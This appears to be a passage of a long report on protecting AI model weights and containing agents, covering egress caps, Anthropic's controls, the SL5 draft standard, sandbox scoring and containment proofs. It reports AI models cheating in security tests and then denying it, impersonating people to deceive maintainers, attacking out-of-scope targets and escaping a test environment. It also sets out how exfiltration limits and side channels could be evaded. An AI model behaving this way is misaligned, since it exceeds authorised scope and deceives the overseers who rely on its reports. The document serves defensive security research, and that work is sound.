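| Specialised language model (0.09) | 90 GB | 11 days | 17 hours |
| Brief rewriting, then coding (0.034) | 34 GB | 29 days | 44 hours |

The real gains could be smaller. The traffic estimate counts 2 bytes per token, but an English token takes about 4 bytes as ordinary text. If the ratios refer to ordinary text, the caps in the last three rows should be about twice as high and the times half as long. Customers who need exact wording, as in a contract or a long program, may also reject a rewritten answer.

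Rinberg and colleagues also tried a method that sends out far less data. A small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and then writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. The much stronger Claude Opus answers them, and Haiku revises its solution. Only the ten answers need to cross the boundary, because the inner centre can run its own copy of Haiku to reproduce the questions. A typical Opus solution to a problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, is about 18,000 bits long, so the ten one-bit answers are about 0.0006 of its length.

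Of the problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model could solve, this method let Haiku solve 23% to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones. But much of the improvement came from making Haiku think again. When Haiku answered its own ten questions, it did at least as well on three of the eight benchmarks as it did with the stronger model's help. On AIME, it solved 10.8% of the problems by itself and 6.9% with help from Opus. Customers who pay for the stronger model would often not get its answer, so an operator could not base a cap on this method yet.

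### Growth in traffic, models and sites

If the operator sets the cap at exactly what the compressed answers need, the copying time is

weight size / (shrinkage factor × compression ratio × daily text).

The time needed to copy the weights is proportional to their size and inversely proportional to the traffic. Traffic and weight size need not grow at the same rate. Google's monthly tokens doubled from about 500 trillion to a quadrillion between May and July 2025. At that pace, specialised compression, which lengthens the copying time elevenfold, would offset only about seven months of traffic growth if the model stayed the same size.

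Greenblatt projected that GPT-6 would generate about 200 trillion tokens in six months and have weights of 100 terabytes. OpenAI's developer API alone was handling about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If a tenth of them were output, it would generate nearly 160 trillion in six months, close to his projection. But 2026 estimates put the largest models at 1 to 10 terabytes, so the ratio of weights to text looks roughly ten to a hundred times less favourable than he assumed. This comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because the API figure covers all of OpenAI's models there and his projection was for one.

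Spreading traffic over more sites allows a lower cap at each, because every site that serves the model has its own copy of the weights but handles only part of the traffic. If 7 terabytes of text a day are spread evenly over ten sites, each needs a cap of 700 gigabytes a day. Copying 1 terabyte of weights from one site then takes 34 hours, compared with 3.4 hours if a single site served everybody. But the operator has ten boundaries to guard, and attackers who get into all ten sites can take a different tenth of the weights from each, which brings the time back to 3.4 hours. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computers from providers whose security is uneven, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's account of the company's second risk report.

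A standard that fixed the cap at 100 gigabytes per site per day would therefore give a developer with little traffic far more room than it needs, while one with heavy traffic from a few sites could not comply. A standard could instead fix the copying time, for example at 30 days, and let each developer calculate its own cap. For weights of 1 terabyte and a shrinkage factor of 16, the cap would be about 2 gigabytes a day. On the estimates above, none of the methods in the table would let a large developer serve its customers within that limit. Developers would also have to recalculate their caps whenever someone found a better way to shrink weights.

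### Small secrets and stolen use

At a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, or about 9 million bits per second, a 256-bit key would get out in less than 30 millionths of a second and a one-megabyte document in under a second. Lowering the cap doesn't help much, because a single 500-word answer to a customer takes up about 3,000 bytes, enough for more than ninety such keys. Operators have to protect passwords, keys and customers' conversations by other means, such as keeping them off the servers or checking what goes out.

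Some valuable parts of a model are also small. A company can adapt a public model by training a low-rank adapter, an add-on that often takes up 10 to 200 megabytes. Anyone can get the public model, so a thief needs to steal only the adapter. Under the cap of 100 gigabytes a day, a 200-megabyte adapter could be taken out in about three minutes. An office with its own server might have a much lower cap because it has less traffic, but even at 0.7 gigabytes a day, the same adapter would take about seven hours.

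Attackers could take over the servers and run the model there for their own purposes instead of copying the weights, which would produce only ordinary amounts of text. Greenblatt considers this much less bad than losing the weights, though it could still cause huge problems. He hopes operators can make it hard to do for long without being detected.

### Anthropic's egress controls

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" alongside its model Claude Opus 4. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold model weights, and security systems can block traffic that looks like a theft. They were among more than 100 security controls under Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which aims to protect weights against criminal groups, corporate spies and other attackers without the resources of a state. Anthropic expected that the limits would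 eventually become low enough to make it very difficult for attackers to copy the weights before being detected, even if they had otherwise significantly compromised its systems.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the control as experimental, whereas many of the other controls follow established practice. Introducing it had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks, whatever the size of the cap. Anthropic also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, and saw the egress controls as a step towards that.

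Anthropic's February 2026 risk report put egress controls first in a list of ten notable security measures. It said they make copying "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than the 2025 goal. ASL-3 was still not meant to withstand state attackers with new techniques or insiders with access to the weights. Anthropic had also stopped defining its safety levels by specific lists of required controls because it found them too rigid. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 report still lists egress limits among ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six. The public therefore can't tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness.

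Anthropic does not state the cap's value in its 2025 announcement, the fuller report that accompanied it or its February 2026 description of the control. Outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to copy the weights without knowing their size, the cap and the burst allowance. The three documents also give no results from tests in which someone tried to get a large file past the limit, although Anthropic does report outside audits and simulated attacks on its security programme as a whole.

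Publishing such details could help attackers. Anthropic redacts parts of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. This is a strong reason to keep private the level of traffic that triggers an alarm, since attackers who knew it could stay just below it. It is a weaker reason to keep the cap private, since knowing that a theft would take at least 30 days doesn't make it any faster. A developer could also publish the minimum time a theft would take without giving the cap.

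The roadmap has no goal for the egress cap. It had a goal of exploring isolated networks, which Anthropic reported on 19 October 2026 as broadly achieved. In May, after initial discussions, the company was sceptical that such networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its staff down, though it had not concentrated on the accompanying physical security. It planned to start running inference systems, which generate the model's answers, in isolated environments soon. It had also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, which could make it harder to hide stolen data in the answers. If the isolated systems serve customers, the answers will still have to leave them, and Anthropic will have to decide how much data to let out. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*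 (2026) would have developers enforce such a limit in hardware.

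## The SL5 draft standard for AI data centres

"SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that the research organisation RAND proposed for protecting model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines each level by the opponent that a system should be able to withstand. An SL1 system should stop amateurs, and an SL2 system should stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. An SL3 system should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. An SL4 system should withstand the standard operations of the leading state hacking groups, which can run more than a hundred a year. An SL5 system should withstand the rare operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

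To decide what each level needs, RAND listed 38 ways to obtain model weights and asked experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely each type of opponent was to succeed with each method. If an opponent scored above 1 for a method, protection against it belonged in the corresponding level and every higher one. RAND interviewed 32 experts, and the scores are rough averages of their opinions. The experts agreed much more about the weaker opponents than about the two strongest types, so the contents of SL4 and SL5 are less certain than those of the lower levels.

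RAND noted that general security frameworks had moved from predefined levels to letting each organisation define its own requirements, so organisations can reach very different ideas of what is enough. RAND finds this reasonable where an organisation is mainly protecting its own business, but a problem where a failure would harm society. It offers its own lists of measures as a starting point rather than a complete standard, and expects to correct them over time. It takes more work to define a level that an auditor could check. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 separate controls for the middle level, which RAND expects developers can implement within six to twelve months.

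### From the building to the weights

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, published version 0.1 of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The standard is an overlay on NIST's catalogue of security measures, meaning it repeats selected entries, adds guidance and fills in some of the values that NIST leaves open. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 specialists, who work for years with up to $1 billion and know methods far ahead of anything public. The draft is voluntary for developers. According to Mondaq, NIST's own draft on AI data centres is also voluntary for private companies.

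The task force mainly considers a developer whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Such a developer would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The network that holds the model would then not have to send answers to the public, so it could be isolated much more strictly.

The outermost layer is the building. Everything with a network path to the protected models must be in a "Red Zone", built to the US rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence (Intelligence Community Directive 705). Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind someone else. Only staff with the highest of five internal clearances may enter without an escort, and two authorised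 people must be present at all times.

The Red Zones contain a network with no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites, including ordinary research offices in a city, as long as each site meets the same building rules. The draft calls this network air-gapped, but the air gap only separates it from the outside world, and encrypted links join its sites.

A research network also has to take in training data and software, any of which could carry an attack. Incoming data waits in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. The task force concedes that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated opponents. An air-gapped machine can also leak data at low rates, and RAND's 38 attack vectors include both digital access to air-gapped networks and signals leaking from equipment.

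The innermost layer consists of "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the computers that work on them directly. Each enclave must be in a single building. It runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and try out code inside it. When a model designs an experiment, the experiment runs in a restricted environment elsewhere on the wider network. The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped too, but they exchange code and answers with the wider network through a controlled connection. They would not count as air-gapped under the official US definition, which allows data to cross only manually.

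### The cap on data leaving an enclave

The limit on that connection comes under SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", in the NIST catalogue. NIST tells organisations to prevent information from getting out and to test this at a frequency they choose. The task force adds that hardware must limit how fast data can leave an enclave. This cap is meant to hold even if every other protection fails and nobody notices the theft.

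Each developer sets its own bandwidth cap. According to the draft, the cap should depend on the model's size and the developer's threat model, and should make theft of the weights infeasible "within acceptable time scales". The draft doesn't define those time scales, and the task force lists specific bandwidth thresholds among its open questions.

Under the copying-time formula for egress caps, that choice can change the cap more than 36-fold. The example again uses 1 terabyte of weights, which attackers can shrink 16-fold. The assumed opponent is willing to spend years, so a cautious developer might want copying to take three years. That requires a cap of 57 megabytes a day, or about 5,300 bits per second. Another developer might settle for 30 days, which allows 2.1 gigabytes a day. Both could claim to comply. RAND's objection to self-defined requirements applies here, since the public would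 share the harm if the second developer were wrong.

Neither cap could support a large public service, but either might be enough for internal use. Fifty-seven megabytes is around 10 million words of plain text, far more than a staff of researchers can read in a day. Like Greenblatt, the task force suggests keeping the model's reasoning inside so that less data leaves. A developer could also send out only the plan of an experiment and let a weaker model on the wider network carry it out.

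But AI research agents could use up the allowance quickly. Their experiments run outside the enclave, so all the code and commands they send to an experiment count towards the cap. Divided among 10,000 agents, 57 megabytes a day is about a thousand words each. The draft acknowledges that SC-7(10) works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and requires other controls where they are not. That condition may be hardest to meet in the draft's own main use case, a laboratory full of automated researchers.

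The draft lists research secrets among the assets to protect, but the cap does as little for them as for passwords and keys. Thiergart, the standard's lead author, pointed out in the talk *Security* (2025) that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that a brief conversation is enough to pass on some of these secrets. Their protection depends on the outer layers and on the people who know them.

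### Where the draft has numbers

The table lists the main values in the draft and some of those that it leaves to developers.

| Requirement | Value | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| Response to an intruder alarm | 5 or 15 minutes | US rules for intelligence facilities |
| Shielding of racks that process protected models | 100 decibels from 1 kHz to 10 GHz, or equivalent | National Security Agency (NSA) specification |
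| Quality of encryption devices between sites | At least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3 | US federal encryption standard |
| Encryption devices on each link | At least two in series, from different suppliers | NSA "Rule of Two" |
| Repeat background checks | Every 18 months for the lowest clearance, every 13 for the highest | The task force's own staff framework |
| Data leaving a weight enclave | Developer decides | None |
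| How often to test for leaks | Developer decides | None |
| Strictness of screening for incoming data | Developer decides, after a risk assessment | None |

The task force took most of the fixed values from older government rules, and they may not suit a data centre. For example, according to the draft's summary of those rules, guards have 15 minutes to respond to an alarm where staff lock secret material in approved containers when they leave the room, and 5 minutes where the material is accessible outside containers. The longer time makes sense for paper in a safe, because the safe delays the thief. A running server cannot go into a safe, so 5 minutes seems the appropriate value for a server hall, but the draft repeats both values without specifying which applies. Five minutes is also ample time to remove a drive, so protection depends heavily on whether the drive is encrypted and whether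 guards can stop the thief on the way out.

Laboratories test the design and tamper resistance of encryption equipment and grade it on the four-level FIPS 140-3 scale. The grade does not specify an attacker's budget. The task force deliberately chose a stricter grade, Level 3, than the US government's cloud-security programme requires, but it doesn't know whether Level 3 is sufficient against the attacker it describes. Government agencies and their contractors can get equipment certified to a higher NSA standard, which the draft says may be preferable if the government cooperates.

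Many of the draft's strictest requirements do not need a number, because an auditor can check directly whether the network has an outside connection, whether any wireless device is in a Red Zone and whether an enclave's processors refuse unsigned code. Other requirements give the auditor little to check. Software for the enclaves must undergo testing "appropriate to the nation-state threat model", and developers choose how to protect chips against tampering according to their own risk assessment. Version 0.1 does not include SC-31, the NIST control on covert channels, though the task force intends later versions to build on much larger government baselines.

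Developers can also choose which parts of the facility rules to apply, depending on whether they are concerned only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage, autonomous AI and stolen research. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager then certifies the building. The task force asks whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection.

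### Shielding and how to test it

Electronic equipment gives off weak electromagnetic signals whenever the currents inside it change, and these can reveal something about the data being processed. Governments call the problem and its countermeasures TEMPEST. The draft requires shielding around every Red Zone, and filtered power supplies because signals can also travel out along power lines. Within the enclaves, it also requires shielded server racks. One reason is that states can pick up information from these emissions, and another is that an advanced AI model might learn to vary them deliberately to communicate.

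Engineers measure a shield by its attenuation, the amount by which it weakens a signal, in decibels (dB):

attenuation = 10 × log₁₀(power without the shield / power with the shield).

Every 10 dB of shielding reduces a signal's power by a factor of ten. A shield of 60 dB lets through a millionth of the power, and the 100 dB that the draft requires for racks lets through a ten-billionth. In open space, the power of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance, so 60 dB of shielding weakens it as much as moving the receiver a thousand times further away.

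IEEE 299, an openly published standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, describes how to test a shielded room. Testers place a transmitting and a receiving antenna a set distance apart with nothing between them and record the signal. They then record it again with the transmitter outside the room and the receiver inside. The difference in decibels is the attenuation at that place and frequency.

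They repeat this at many frequencies, because a metal wall stops radio waves far better than it stops slowly changing magnetic fields. They also test doors, seams, air vents and cable entries, where shields usually leak. A solid steel wall may reach 100 dB at a frequency where its worn door seal reaches only 60 dB, so 10,000 times as much power gets through at the door. Because seals wear, a shield that passed when it was new has to be tested again after years of use.

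IEEE 299 applies to enclosures that measure at least 2 metres in every direction. Server racks are narrower, so testers need a different method, such as IEEE 299.1, the companion standard for smaller enclosures. The draft gives a required attenuation for racks but no interval for retesting them. For the Red Zones, it refers to government TEMPEST documents instead of stating a value in decibels.

Even the 100 dB figure is provisional. The task force has not settled whether racks need the full NSA specification or only a reduced one, which TEMPEST zone class should apply to Red Zones, or whether enclaves need separate racks, rooms or buildings. These decisions affect each other. A rack in a shielded room benefits from both shields, so a developer with a very well shielded room could perhaps accept a weaker rack, but only if it doesn't have to keep secrets from the owners of neighbouring racks.

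### Links between sites

The task force doesn't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in series. The draft currently allows such links for the wider network but forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Data too large for an enclave's cap has to travel on encrypted storage media, under guard or with other physical safeguards.

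This could be a serious problem for developers who train one model at several sites. In ordinary distributed training, each site calculates gradients, which are used to correct the weights, and the sites combine them before continuing. A full set of gradients has one number for each parameter, so it is about as large as the weights. A cap that makes stealing the weights take three years would therefore make one exchange of gradients take about as long, unless the gradients could be compressed much more than the weights.

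Couriers can carry the data between sites on storage media, but slowly. A training run that updated its weights every 30 seconds (an invented figure) would normally combine gradients 2,880 times a day, whereas a courier might manage one exchange. The draft suggests, as a speculative example, daily courier exchanges for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Sites can produce many such attempts independently before they need to combine what they have learned. The task force accepts that training across sites may be infeasible under its rules and asks for ideas. A developer could avoid the problem by doing all its training in one building, if enough electricity were available there.

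### Building for an opponent several years away

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Most of the measures in version 0.1 would take far longer than six months if a developer started from scratch. Chip makers have to design security features into a processor before they manufacture it, and a developer can't add continuous shielding to a finished building at short notice. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers will probably automate much of AI research before they reach SL5 unless they change course. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were only finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

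Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 work on the security levels, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States should develop the tools now, which would not in itself slow AI progress, and decide later whether to use them. But preparation is expensive, and he estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. A developer that pays for such a facility and never needs it will be at a disadvantage against competitors that spent the money on computing.

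The main objection to writing the requirements now is that attackers' capabilities will have changed by the time the data centres are ready. A standard based on RAND's scores, which describe what attackers could do in 2024, could be out of date before anyone complies with it. RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially, and it assumed that states have methods unknown to the experts it consulted.

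This affects some requirements much more than others. Walls and interlocking doors should remain useful against almost any opponent. Shielding loses value gradually and predictably, since a receiver that can detect signals ten times weaker cancels out 10 dB of it. The egress cap is more vulnerable, because the developer has to lower it whenever someone finds a better way to compress model weights. But the cap is supposed to be in hardware so that no intruder can change it through software, so the developer would have to replace the device, or else install an adjustable one and accept that an intruder might adjust it too. Setting a very low cap from the start would leave a margin for better compression, but it would restrict the research that the enclave is there to support.

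The draft also treats misaligned AI models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as a kind of insider threat, but version 0.1 contains no measures specifically against them. Thiergart said in her talk that no system specification can contain a superintelligence indefinitely. She still favours strong containment because it would give people time to find better solutions. On that view, a standard's designers would need some idea of how long containment would last, but the draft gives no estimate.

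Nevo proposes building small pilot facilities before any full-scale construction. These would run finished models but not train them, so engineers could test the security measures and correct the design while mistakes were still cheap to fix. In 2025, Thiergart considered it an open question whether developers could run models for users at all under SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that they could, in purpose-built centres with data links that physically allow traffic in only one direction, and that such centres could be built today with proven technology. Because these centres would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

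## Scores, tests and proofs for agent sandboxes

RAND's levels grade how well a developer protects model weights, not how well a sandbox contains the agent running inside it. Teams also use the word "sandbox" for different things: a container, a virtual machine, or only a restriction that stops the agent from writing to a certain folder. In March 2026, a developer writing as georgebuilds released a public scheme for scoring agent sandboxes, introduced in *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*.

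### Seven layers and their scores

The taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers. Compute isolation separates the agent from the host computer, and resource limits stop it from using up the host's memory or processing time. Three more layers control which files the agent can reach, which network destinations it can contact, and which passwords and keys it can see. Action governance restricts what the agent does with the access it has been given, for example by letting it read from a database but not delete anything. The last layer records what the agent did.

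Each layer gets a strength from 0 to 4. The examples in the table are for the network layer.

| Strength | Meaning | Network example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No control | Unrestricted connection |
| 1 | The agent can bypass the control | Filter settings that a program can ignore |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the control, and the operator can change it | A software filter that all traffic has to pass through |
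| 3 | The kernel enforces the control, and nobody can relax it during the session | A filter in the kernel |
| 4 | The protected thing, or the route to it, does not exist inside the sandbox | No network device |

Each layer also gets a granularity score from 0 to 3 for how finely the operator can adjust the control. An on/off switch gets 1, an allowlist gets 2, and rules that examine the content of each request get 3. Finer control is not necessarily stronger. For example, a sandbox with no network device gets 4 for strength but 1 for granularity.

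### Sum or minimum

Adding up the seven strengths can hide a weak layer. Suppose sandbox A has a strength of 4 on six layers and 1 on the network layer, while sandbox B has 3 on all seven. A's total is 25 and B's is 21, but A is worse at stopping data from leaving. A's agent can't see any passwords, but it can bypass the network control and send the project's files anywhere, whereas B's agent would first have to defeat the kernel.

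The total is also arbitrary, because the strengths are ranks and the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 3 to 4. Someone who thinks the most important difference is whether the agent can bypass a control could number the five grades 0, 1, 10, 11 and 12. A would then total 73 and B 77, so their order would reverse even though neither sandbox had changed.

The minimum doesn't have this problem, because A's weakest layer ranks below B's under any numbering that keeps the grades in order. But a minimum over all seven layers can be too harsh. A sandbox with a strength of 4 in every layer except logging, where it has 0, would score the same as no sandbox at all, although very little could leave it.

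The taxonomy's scoring document, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, avoids both problems by giving no overall score. It lists seven threats and sets thresholds for the layers that matter to each. To fully address data theft, a sandbox needs a strength of at least 2 in each of its file, network and credential layers. B meets all three thresholds, but A meets only two, so it counts as partly addressing the threat. The thresholds for sandbox escape are 3 for compute isolation and 2 for resource limits. An ordinary container gets only 2 for compute isolation, so it can't fully address that threat.

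These thresholds are in effect a minimum over the relevant layers. They lose some information, because a sandbox with a strength of 2 on all three data-theft layers gets the same mark as one with 4 on all three. An operator who needs more than the threshold has to look at the individual strengths and set a local limit. For code from an untrusted source, the scoring document recommends a compute isolation strength of 4.

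### Combining products

According to georgebuilds, no single product covers all seven layers, so users should combine products and take the higher score at each layer. The commercial service E2B scores 4, 4, 4, 2 and 1 on the first five layers and 1 for logging, and it has no action governance. Its low credential score means the agent can read any secrets the user passes in, so E2B only partly addresses data theft. Adding the policy tool Warden raises the credential, action and logging layers to 2, and the combination passes all three data-theft thresholds.

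Combined scores leave out some detail. On the file layer, E2B has a strength of 4 with on/off control, and Warden has a strength of 2 with list-based control. The combination gets E2B's pair of scores, which don't show that Warden adds finer, though weaker, control over files.

### Where the scores come from

The scoring document ranks evidence, with hands-on testing first, then source code, official documentation and indirect sources such as marketing pages. At the time of the announcement, 26 products had scores. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, points out that nearly all the entries came from documentation rather than testing. The published scores also describe each product as a customer could configure it, with a note if the default is weaker. Pirch and colleagues found that operating agent systems securely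 took detailed knowledge, so many customers probably have a weaker sandbox than the one scored.

A user can check a real installation by running the taxonomy's probe, a small program that tests the controls from inside the sandbox. Where the probe's result and the documentation disagree, the probe's result takes precedence under the scoring document. But the probe can't detect monitoring that runs outside the sandbox, and it can report no isolation for a virtual machine with an ordinary kernel, which lowers the score from 4 to 0.

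The head of Coder also tried to score the OpenAI test environment whose agents broke into Hugging Face, but public accounts left out most of the necessary details. The network layer seemed to score a 2, enough to pass the data-theft threshold, but the agents got through the filter by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. According to the article, the taxonomy lacks a layer for what happens after containment fails, such as an automatic cut-off, and its logging score doesn't measure how quickly a warning reaches a person.

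### Evidence from tests

The taxonomy excludes the agent, on the grounds that a sandbox controls what an agent can do, not what it chooses to do. But what an agent can do also depends on its skill. In 2026, researchers disclosed a nearly decade-old flaw in the Linux kernel that let a program gain privileges it should not have. A layer enforced by that kernel could have had a strength of 3 all that time, whether or not an agent could find the flaw. The result of a test with a real agent does depend on the agent's skill.

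Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, set out what evidence a test needs before anyone relies on it to deploy a system. They use "sandbox" broadly, for driving simulators and industrial test rigs as well as software environments, and assess each one on fifteen dimensions. Several of these concern physical machines, such as how realistically a simulator reproduces a robot's grip. The most relevant ones for a software agent include:

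- containment, for which an assessor needs records such as a network diagram, firewall rules and access logs
- observability, meaning whether the logs capture what is needed to explain a failure
- reproducibility, which requires the exact versions, settings and scripts so that someone else can repeat the test
- attack and fault injection, which requires a threat model and a record of the attacks tried
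- transfer, meaning evidence that results in the test environment match results in real use.

Each dimension gets a grade of Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent, or Unclear if there is too little public evidence. Singh and colleagues avoid numerical scores because these would suggest more precision than the evidence usually supports. For containment to be graded Strong, the operator must have tested both the boundary and the means of stopping the system.

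The assessor then writes down the claim that the test is supposed to support and chooses the dimensions that the claim can't do without. The claim can get no higher grade than the weakest of these:

grade of the claim = min(grades of all necessary dimensions).

One of the paper's examples uses WebArena and ToolSandbox, two environments where agents carry out tasks with simulated websites and tools. Suppose a developer claims that an agent with high scores there can safely use real accounts. Observability and reproducibility could be graded Strong if the records are complete. Attack injection would be Weak if the tests included no hidden malicious instructions. Containment is Absent for this claim because there is no evidence that the permission controls would contain an agent with real accounts. That makes the overall grade Absent too, and running more tasks would not raise it. The developer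 could still make the narrower claim that the agent completed the recorded tasks with the tools it had.

The paper's four worked examples are all based on existing literature, and it reports no new experiments, so it shows how the method would work but not whether it predicts failures in practice. Choosing the necessary dimensions also takes judgement. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice and forbid dropping a dimension because its grade is inconvenient, but assessors with different threat models could still grade the same claim differently. Singh and colleagues also point out that a Strong result is not a probability of safety.

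The system being tested may also corrupt the evidence. AISI found that every model it examined tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counts any forbidden or out-of-scope action taken to complete the task as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and models often did not admit it when asked afterwards. An assessor therefore can't rely on the agent's own account and needs records that the agent can't alter.

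### The same test with different agents

In September 2026, AISI reported how three OpenAI models behaved in a simulated security test. The environment included imitation internet services and open-source software projects that were outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on such software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive the projects' developers. It often asked for permission before attacking, and when an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated that as approval.

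These percentages measure behaviour, not breaches of isolation. The targets were simulated, and no agent reached a live system. A well-built sandbox might still contain an agent that attacks out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, and an agent that never tries to leave provides little evidence about whether the boundary would hold. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such activity. In its view, the main limitation is that the models may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

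Even the ranking of the models depends on the test. OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. A blog post by the security company Socket, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, gives OpenAI's figures for going beyond the authorised target as 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. If a standard allowed out-of-scope actions in at most 10% of runs, Sol would pass and Astra would fail on AISI's figures, but OpenAI's figures would reverse those results. Such a limit would need to specify the tasks, instructions and active safeguards as precisely as the percentage.

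### How long a test result lasts

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to take control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, typically in about 15 hours and at a cost of $168. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs only about 5% of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate in this test is probably higher than 78%.

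A test with Sol alone would therefore have poorly predicted how well the network would withstand the next model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

The result doesn't show that these models can break into any well-defended company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no human defenders or AI systems responded to the attacks. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they had no login details. Because of this error, their success is weaker evidence about the outer boundary than about the defences behind it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that future versions will correct the error.

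One way to plan for more capable agents is to give each test result an expiry date. In December 2025, the UK government reported AISI's estimate that the length of some cyber tasks that AI systems can complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Suppose breaking out of a sandbox would take an expert eight hours, and the best current agents can manage tasks of one hour. If progress continued at a constant rate, the result would last for

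doubling time × log₂(8 / 1) = 8 × 3 = 24 months.

If the doubling time fell to four months, the result would last only twelve months. The calculation also assumes that someone can estimate how long an escape would take, which is hard when the escape depends on a flaw nobody has found yet. AISI's failed prediction for Zero Energy shows how unreliable such dates may be. After that result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

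### Proving what the software will allow

A proof that covers every possible agent would still hold when a more capable agent appeared. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that an agentic framework, the program that turns a model's output into actions such as opening a file, carries out only actions that comply with a written policy. The proof makes no assumptions about the model's intentions or intelligence, and allows it to request any action on the framework's list, at any time and in any order.

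As a hypothetical example, a framework might limit a model to 50 steps. It starts a counter at 0. When the model requests a step and the counter is below 50, the framework carries out the step and adds 1. Otherwise, it refuses. If the counter was at most 50 before a request, it is still at most 50 afterwards, because it either stayed the same or rose from 49 or less. Since it started at 0, it can never exceed 50, no matter how many requests the model makes or what they contain.

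The real proof applies the same reasoning at two levels. Moon and Varshney first prove that a simplified model of the framework obeys the policy for every sequence of requests. They then prove that every step in a more detailed model corresponds to a permitted step in the simplified one. A program called Dafny checks both parts.

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a very small framework, with an interface of four types of action. The policy allowed the agent to read files only in its workspace, call only tools on an allowlist, and continue only up to a maximum number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs for two example agents, in four runs altogether. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program. They also gave the finished software both permitted and forbidden requests, and it recorded only permitted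 actions.

This approach suits fixed numerical limits. A proven step limit applies to any model, and an egress cap could work the same way if the framework counted every byte it sent.

The guarantee assumes that the agent can affect the outside world only through the checked interface, a condition Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. An agent that can run its own code with a network connection can bypass the interface. The proof also does not cover faults in the programming language, operating system or hardware, or timing and other side channels. An agent could therefore comply with the policy and still signal through the timing of its permitted actions, a problem the Orange Book tried to limit. Moon and Varshney recommend an ordinary sandbox underneath the framework to cover these gaps.

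The interface also has to be narrow. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", a proof that the agent used only permitted actions guarantees very little. Many coding agents need that action, so their developers would have to replace it with more limited ones, which would make the agents somewhat less useful.

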